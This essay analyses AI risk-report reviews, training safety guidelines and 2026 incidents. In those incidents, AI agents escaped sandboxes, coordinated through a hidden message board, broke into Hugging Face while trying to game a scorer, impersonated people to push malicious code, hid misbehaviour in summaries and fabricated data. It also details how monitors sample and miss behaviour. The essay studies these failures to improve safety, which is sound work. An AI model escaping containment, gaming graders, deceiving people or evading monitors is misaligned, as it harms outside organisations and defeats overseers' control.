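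METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

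METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence about harms that show up quickly, but much weaker evidence about hidden weaknesses in code or poisoned training data, which might do no damage until a later model arrives.

Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) still recommends reading its review of the original version. That review better shows what a company's own process overlooks, because the later one describes the issues that remained after outside feedback.

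### The survey about automated research

In May 2026, METR was more critical of one section of Anthropic's broader report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

Much of the criticism concerns a staff survey. METR objects to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. METR also cites its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

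METR also objects that Anthropic missed a scenario in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can fully automate it. Suppose a model does 80% of the work on every project almost instantly, and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed. Projects could then finish up to five times faster, although the model can't replace a single researcher. A company that asks its staff only whether the model could replace a colleague could miss this speedup, because they can truthfully answer no. If controls take effect only once a model can replace people, analysing full automation doesn't cover this scenario, even though full automation sounds more severe.

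METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's argument, like the one in the particle collider's safety report, was flawed, although its conclusion was probably right. A board deciding from the original report alone would have had much less reason for confidence.

### Sorting the criticisms

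METR grades Anthropic's claims on whether the company provides enough information and whether its reasoning is rigorous. It has no separate grade for missing hazards. In each of the two sabotage reviews, only one row of the assessment asks whether the pathways together are enough. The table sorts some of METR's criticisms by the kind of mistake they describe:

| Kind of mistake | METR's criticism | Document |
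|---|---|---|
| Missing scenario | AI slows safety research by steering a team in the wrong direction | Pilot |
| Missing scenario | Harmful influence spreads among copies outside Anthropic, then reaches copies inside | Opus 4.6 report, original version |
| Missing scenario | AI speeds up AI research before automating it fully | Broader report |
| Weak evidence | The model may recognise tests and behave differently in them | Pilot and Opus 4.6 report |
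| Weak evidence | Small staff surveys provide much of the evidence about capabilities | Opus 4.6 report and broader report |
| Weak evidence | Nobody trained the model to hide its reasoning to see how well it could do so | Opus 4.6 report |
| Weak reasoning | Anthropic did not explain its difficulty ratings | Pilot |
| Weak reasoning | A signal that makes a model misbehave might also work on the AI monitoring it | Opus 4.6 report |
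| Weak reasoning | Anthropic treats being easy to trick as a sign of low capability | Pilot |

Some criticisms fit more than one group. The one about AI monitors, for example, also points to a missing scenario, because it describes a shared cause that could defeat two controls at once. METR also complained that the Opus 4.6 report had no expiry condition for the case where another major developer uses Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had listed the pathway but not this change, which would make it much more dangerous.

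However they are sorted, most of METR's criticisms concern evidence and reasoning, and METR rated two of the three missing scenarios as minor. This may be because Anthropic's lists are good. But METR read each list before judging whether anything was missing, so it may have overlooked omissions, as the mechanics did with the shortened fault tree. All three missing scenarios closely resemble hazards that Anthropic had already discussed, which is some evidence for this second explanation.

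METR could check the company's list of pathways by having two or three of its staff spend a day writing their own before they open the next risk report. They would work only from a description of the model and how the company uses it, then compare the two lists.

### Scope set by law and by thresholds

Regulation also affects what companies examine. Companies can sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks from its model. As in nuclear practice, it identifies the risks first and then develops scenarios for each one. But the company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should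 be, and it can satisfy the Code without showing that they cover the rest of the risk.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks in the Californian law and the systemic risks in the European one. Its processes apply to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the company's oversight. Anthropic's pilot had almost the opposite scope. It concentrated on internal use, and two of its nine pathways involved outside customers. OpenAI's framework seems to exclude internal hazards that don't involve getting around oversight, such as a serious but unintentional error in safety research, although OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond the legal requirements.

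Many companies also use thresholds, and a model that stays below one needs fewer protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has compared scenario-based thresholds for biological risk with other kinds. A model might reach a scenario-based threshold if it could guide a beginner through every step of making a particular virus. It might reach a capability threshold if it were better than most experts at solving laboratory problems. The scenario is closer to an actual harm, and a failed step in the test is easy to interpret. But a model could fail to help the beginner and still save a trained biologist months of work. The capability threshold would be more likely to catch such a model, but some models that pose little danger would also reach it.

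### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving its own AI agents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

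The technical part of the guidelines is organised by control. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a developer should train the model to behave as intended, contain it in case it doesn't, and monitor it in case containment fails. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks to avoid rewarding cheating. Automated graders aren't allowed to see the model's reasoning, so the model has less incentive to disguise it. Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain it, to find gaps before they show up in a training run.

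Starting from controls makes the guidelines easy to act on, and some of the controls are general enough to stop hazards nobody has listed. But a team that follows every guideline still needs scenarios to work out how good each control has to be. In the earlier example of stolen data, the requirement for monitoring came from the severity of the theft and the failure rate of isolation. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a monitoring system that can catch known types of misaligned behaviour, which leaves open how anyone would notice an unknown type.

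The operational rules do more to expose omissions. Another team member must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Each of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then veto the run. This resembles the second team that Ord and colleagues recommend, but needs fewer people. The dissenter can point out an omission even if the rest of the document has no heading for it, though a colleague who works on similar models may have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the case. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run. By contrast, the Nimrod's project team could leave hazards open for years partly because doing so did not halt anything.

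In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Beside their heading "Residual risk completeness", he writes that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a control blocks it or the model strategically gives up, which would help the company discover hazards. If controls stop 99 out of 100 attempts and the company investigates only the one that succeeds, it misses 99 chances to learn about a failure mode before it causes damage.

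The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use by staff and customers. OpenAI filled part of this gap in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. It too organises the protections by layer. OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This general control has the same strengths and limits as isolation in the stolen-data example.

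OpenAI also agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its work from within. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Like Anthropic's general claims, these have the advantage of not depending on any particular scenario. But they cover only one family of hazards, and all four could be true of a model that makes a disastrous mistake without attempting subversion. Apollo plans to publish a list of the questions it couldn't assess, which would help show the limits of its assurance.

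### Orphan risks and the case for a narrow scope

In July 2026, Maynard called harms that no company's framework covers "orphan risks". An example might be a chatbot that makes millions of people slightly worse at judging evidence. It has no hidden goal, doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and never does enough damage in a single day to count as a catastrophe. Each company can have a good reason for leaving such a harm out of each of its documents. People can see the gap only by comparing the documents, and nobody is responsible for doing that.

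Still, there are good reasons for a narrow scope. Anthropic needed six months to analyse nine pathways for one kind of risk, and METR could question individual claims because the subject was narrow enough to examine closely. A report on every possible harm from a general-purpose model would probably be vague and late. Catastrophes also deserve special attention because society may not get a chance to correct them, whereas courts, regulators and customers can respond to gradual harms, if slowly.

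A company can keep its scope narrow without neglecting harms if it says where each excluded harm is dealt with. Anthropic's pilot leaves out deliberate misuse by people, for example, and Bowman and colleagues note that other parts of the company's safety policy already address high-stakes misuse. The pilot also leaves out flattery. Anthropic had measured flattery for the document it published when it released the model, but measuring how often a model flatters people doesn't show that the amount is acceptable. If a company had to name someone responsible for each excluded harm, it would have to notice any harm that nobody was responsible for.

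## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of scope

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during safety tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In September, a model that OpenAI was training offline found a way onto the internet. All three organisations have published accounts of what they expected and what happened instead. These accounts help show whether the organisations had left each hazard out of their plans or had known about it and failed to control it.

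### Four incidents

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that protect its public products, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. Agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some of its private code.

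Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack for METR and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, which fits their finding that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers.

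After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its model Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, with three organisations affected in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it had no internet access, when in fact it did, because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided the test environments. Claude mostly assumed that the real organisations were part of the exercise. One older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest of the three models involved stopped.

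AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 actions beyond what the test allowed. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The last incident began on 20 September, when a model in training at OpenAI used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

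### Five questions about each incident

| Question | OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic: three breaches | AISI: test runs | OpenAI: September training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had published documents named this kind of event? | Broadly, as cyber offence and loss of control | Partly, as escape to an outside server | Partly, in guidance on sandboxes | Yes, in the August incident report |
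| Which control did people assume would hold? | Isolation from the internet | Isolation from the internet, which was not in place | The agents' own restraint | Isolation from the internet |
| Who discovered it, and how long after it began? | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the link 12 days after the escape | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest breach | AISI, after about three days | OpenAI, within 15 minutes |
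| What kind of failure was it? | A known hazard with unresolved warnings, plus an apparent omission (mass cooperation) | A known hazard whose control was missing | An accepted risk that had grown, plus an omission (deceiving strangers) | A known hazard whose control failed |
| What did the organisation add afterwards? | Stricter isolation, monitoring of research runs, faster shutdown | More monitoring of test records, closer checks on contractors | Tighter internet limits, live monitoring | Large-scale attacks on its own sandboxes, as part of its safety cases |

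Some of these answers are judgements. The July attack in particular doesn't fit neatly under one heading, because several things went wrong at once.

### What the organisations had foreseen

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, included cyber offence and loss of control among its risk areas, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But the framework counted a risk as systemic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that exposes passwords and some private code would normally fall well short of this, so the framework could cover the right category of risk and still leave out the event. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warned of this problem when it criticised analysts who exclude small failures before recording them.

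OpenAI's engineers had identified the hazard more specifically. They had designed the network controls partly to prevent "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity".

Anthropic had also considered escape as one of the pathways in its sabotage reports. But those reports cover models that act against their developer's intentions, and in most of these runs Claude seems to have believed it was doing what Anthropic had asked. A model with harmless goals can still attack a real company if its developer has told it that everything it sees is a simulation. Tests for harmful goals wouldn't reveal this danger, but a working barrier would have stopped Claude whatever it believed.

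AISI had weighed the risk of giving agents internet access and accepted it for earlier models. It acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A residual risk accepted one year can therefore be an unresolved hazard the next. Expiry conditions like those in Anthropic's 2025 report are a sensible response. AISI hadn't expected agents to target real people at all, so that part of the incident involved a hazard it had missed.

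Controls also helped create these hazards. Three of the four incidents happened during tests meant to make AI safer, and the testers had turned safeguards off to get accurate results. In July, the agents exchanged messages through a shared service that OpenAI had provided partly to reduce their direct contact with the internet. An analyst who listed an AI model's hazards before anyone designed its tests would probably have missed both problems.

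### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken over part of the test infrastructure. OpenAI took that part offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

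According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response, and that in early July the leaders handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, according to Dubach, and disclosed the attack three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. OpenAI received a new alert on 19 July and connected its own agents to the attack the next day, 55 days after the first recorded warning.

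As with the Nimrod, people had recorded a hazard and left it unresolved, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Stopping every run after every alert would make testing almost impossible, so the on-call staff's advice in June may have looked reasonable. It is harder to defend restarting the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a system.

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected the breaches, and Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI found its incident when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

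### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first response was to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, according to its August publication *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

After the September incident, OpenAI set teams of its most capable agents to attack those environments. The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, which separate an agent from the computer it runs on, and hidden ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors noticing. The company fixed weaknesses the agents had found and made this kind of large-scale attack part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

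OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and agents practise browsing on saved copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI didn't explain what those safeguards would be. A stated test for restoring access would make it harder for the company to yield to commercial pressure.

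In its post of 18 November, OpenAI describes how its protections change as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by customers. During research, when the company is least sure that a model will behave well, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls around the whole system. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and no longer trusts sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

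OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. In July, after OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face, it took three days to shut down nearly all work that used the main model and closely related models. Six days after that, staff found one more version still running.

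The new monitoring works in stages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish. A lightweight program first looks for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. AI reviewers then read the reasoning and actions in anything it flags, and people review the most serious cases. OpenAI is still studying whether the program can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the AI reviewers a random 5% of what the program doesn't flag.

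That sample is one of the few measures in any of these plans for finding hazards nobody has described. Its value depends on how often a behaviour occurs. If the program misses a behaviour that occurs 59 times, and each instance has an independent 5% chance of selection, the probability that the reviewers see at least one instance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If the behaviour occurs only once, the probability is 5%. The reviewers must also recognise it as a problem.

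OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had claimed in August that its monitors would have given more than a day's warning. The more precise claim dates from 29 October, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published.

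The result is plausible, since the agents' written reasoning was often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI had spent months studying this attack and improving its monitors in response, so a good score on it is little evidence of how the monitors would handle a different attack. The agents in the recording also couldn't react to the monitors. OpenAI had a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

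For this reason, a change in the rules for staff may matter as much as the monitors. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

### Would a longer list have helped?

Some of the missing entries could have been drawn from earlier work. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues had already described AI agents together causing harm that none could cause alone. Mylius later analysed an AI research agent and examined what would happen if staff were too slow to shut it down, and why they might be. If OpenAI had worked through both possibilities for its own tests, it might have looked for ways that agents could communicate and given its on-call staff clearer instructions.

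Anthropic's breaches are the strongest argument for a hazard list. An entry reading "the test machine can reach the internet" would have needed a name and a date beside it, and someone could have checked it by trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox. Anthropic agrees that careful checks of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A contractor and a developer need a shared written list when each thinks the other has dealt with a hazard.

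The July attack is a weaker case. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages between those agents. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An analyst could have listed "some tasks are impossible" as a minor flaw that makes test scores less accurate. To foresee a cyberattack, she would have had to combine it with two other entries, and as a list grows, combinations of three quickly become too numerous to check.

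Specialists might not have taken that combination seriously even if they had thought of it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident "absolutely wild".

A longer list would also not have addressed the hazards OpenAI had already listed. Its engineers knew that agents might reach the internet, and by late May some staff knew that agents had done so.

### Would "the sandbox fails" have been enough?

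If OpenAI had assumed that the agents would get out of the sandbox, its engineers would have had to ask who would notice, how quickly anyone could stop the agents and what the agents could reach in the meantime. They could have asked these questions without predicting the impossible tasks or the message board. In July, the first two answers would have been alarming, because the monitors that look for misaligned behaviour weren't running in that test and OpenAI had no quick way to stop every copy of a model.

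The same assumption would have protected Anthropic, although its sandbox failed for a different reason. An alarm for any internet contact would have gone off whether the agents had broken out or someone had left the connection open.

The September incident is the closest this approach has come to a trial. By then, OpenAI had stopped relying on the sandbox alone. When the sandbox failed again, for a new reason, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection did not depend on anyone having listed that mistake in the network settings beforehand. However, this is one success at a company where everyone was watching for another escape, and a quieter period would be a harder test.

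The assumption doesn't hold for AISI's incident, because the sandbox didn't fail. The agents used a connection they were allowed to use, and AISI found no attempt to break into its other systems. An alarm for any contact with the internet would have gone off constantly and been no use to the staff. AISI needed a monitor that could distinguish an agent downloading software from an agent deceiving a volunteer, and it would have learned this only from a different scenario, such as an agent misusing the access it has. OpenAI's models will also have permitted internet access as they move from training to everyday work, so a scenario about sandboxes will cover less and less of the risk.

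The assumption should also specify how many agents escape. An engineer who imagined one escaped agent might plan for one person to read its records. In July there were more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 194 hours, or almost five working weeks, to read at ten seconds each. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. "A thousand agents get out and cooperate" would be a much better bounding scenario than "the sandbox fails", because it would show that human reviewers can't keep up.

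The choice of scenario looks easier in hindsight than it was. In June, a developer looking for its worst case might reasonably have chosen a terrorist who uses its model to build a biological weapon. That scenario would have led to better filters for the public product, but OpenAI had to switch off such filters for this test.

The bounding assumption still looks like the more efficient way to identify the controls missing in these four incidents. It would have covered three of the incidents with little need to predict their causes. A hazard list would have been most useful for checking that the controls existed, as in Anthropic's case, and for noticing the AISI agents' open connection, which the assumption did not cover.

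### The incidents people hear about

This comparison probably favours bounding too much, because incidents in which an agent contacts outside computers are easier to discover. The agent leaves traces in network records, and its victims may complain. All four incidents are of this kind, so a scenario about the internet unsurprisingly covers most of them.

Other failures are much harder to notice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six further cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, copies of a model wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users. In another, a model couldn't find some figures it had been asked for, so it invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. Even a perfect sandbox would not have prevented either failure. An agent that did the same in safety research would produce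 the subtly wrong study in the earlier worked example, and no outside company would report the problem.

Nobody knows how many such cases there are. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The figure of 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit, but even a much smaller number would make four incidents a poor sample. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them will also appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

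The test conditions make it hard to estimate how common this behaviour would be elsewhere. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Anthropic's own review, which covered several models, found 6 such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Much of the difference must come from the setting, since AISI's agents all had internet access and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI similarly found that agents in ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software that its customers use.

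Those experiments give some reassurance about the public products but much less about the laboratories. Researchers there will keep testing their newest models with the safeguards off because they need to know what the models can do.
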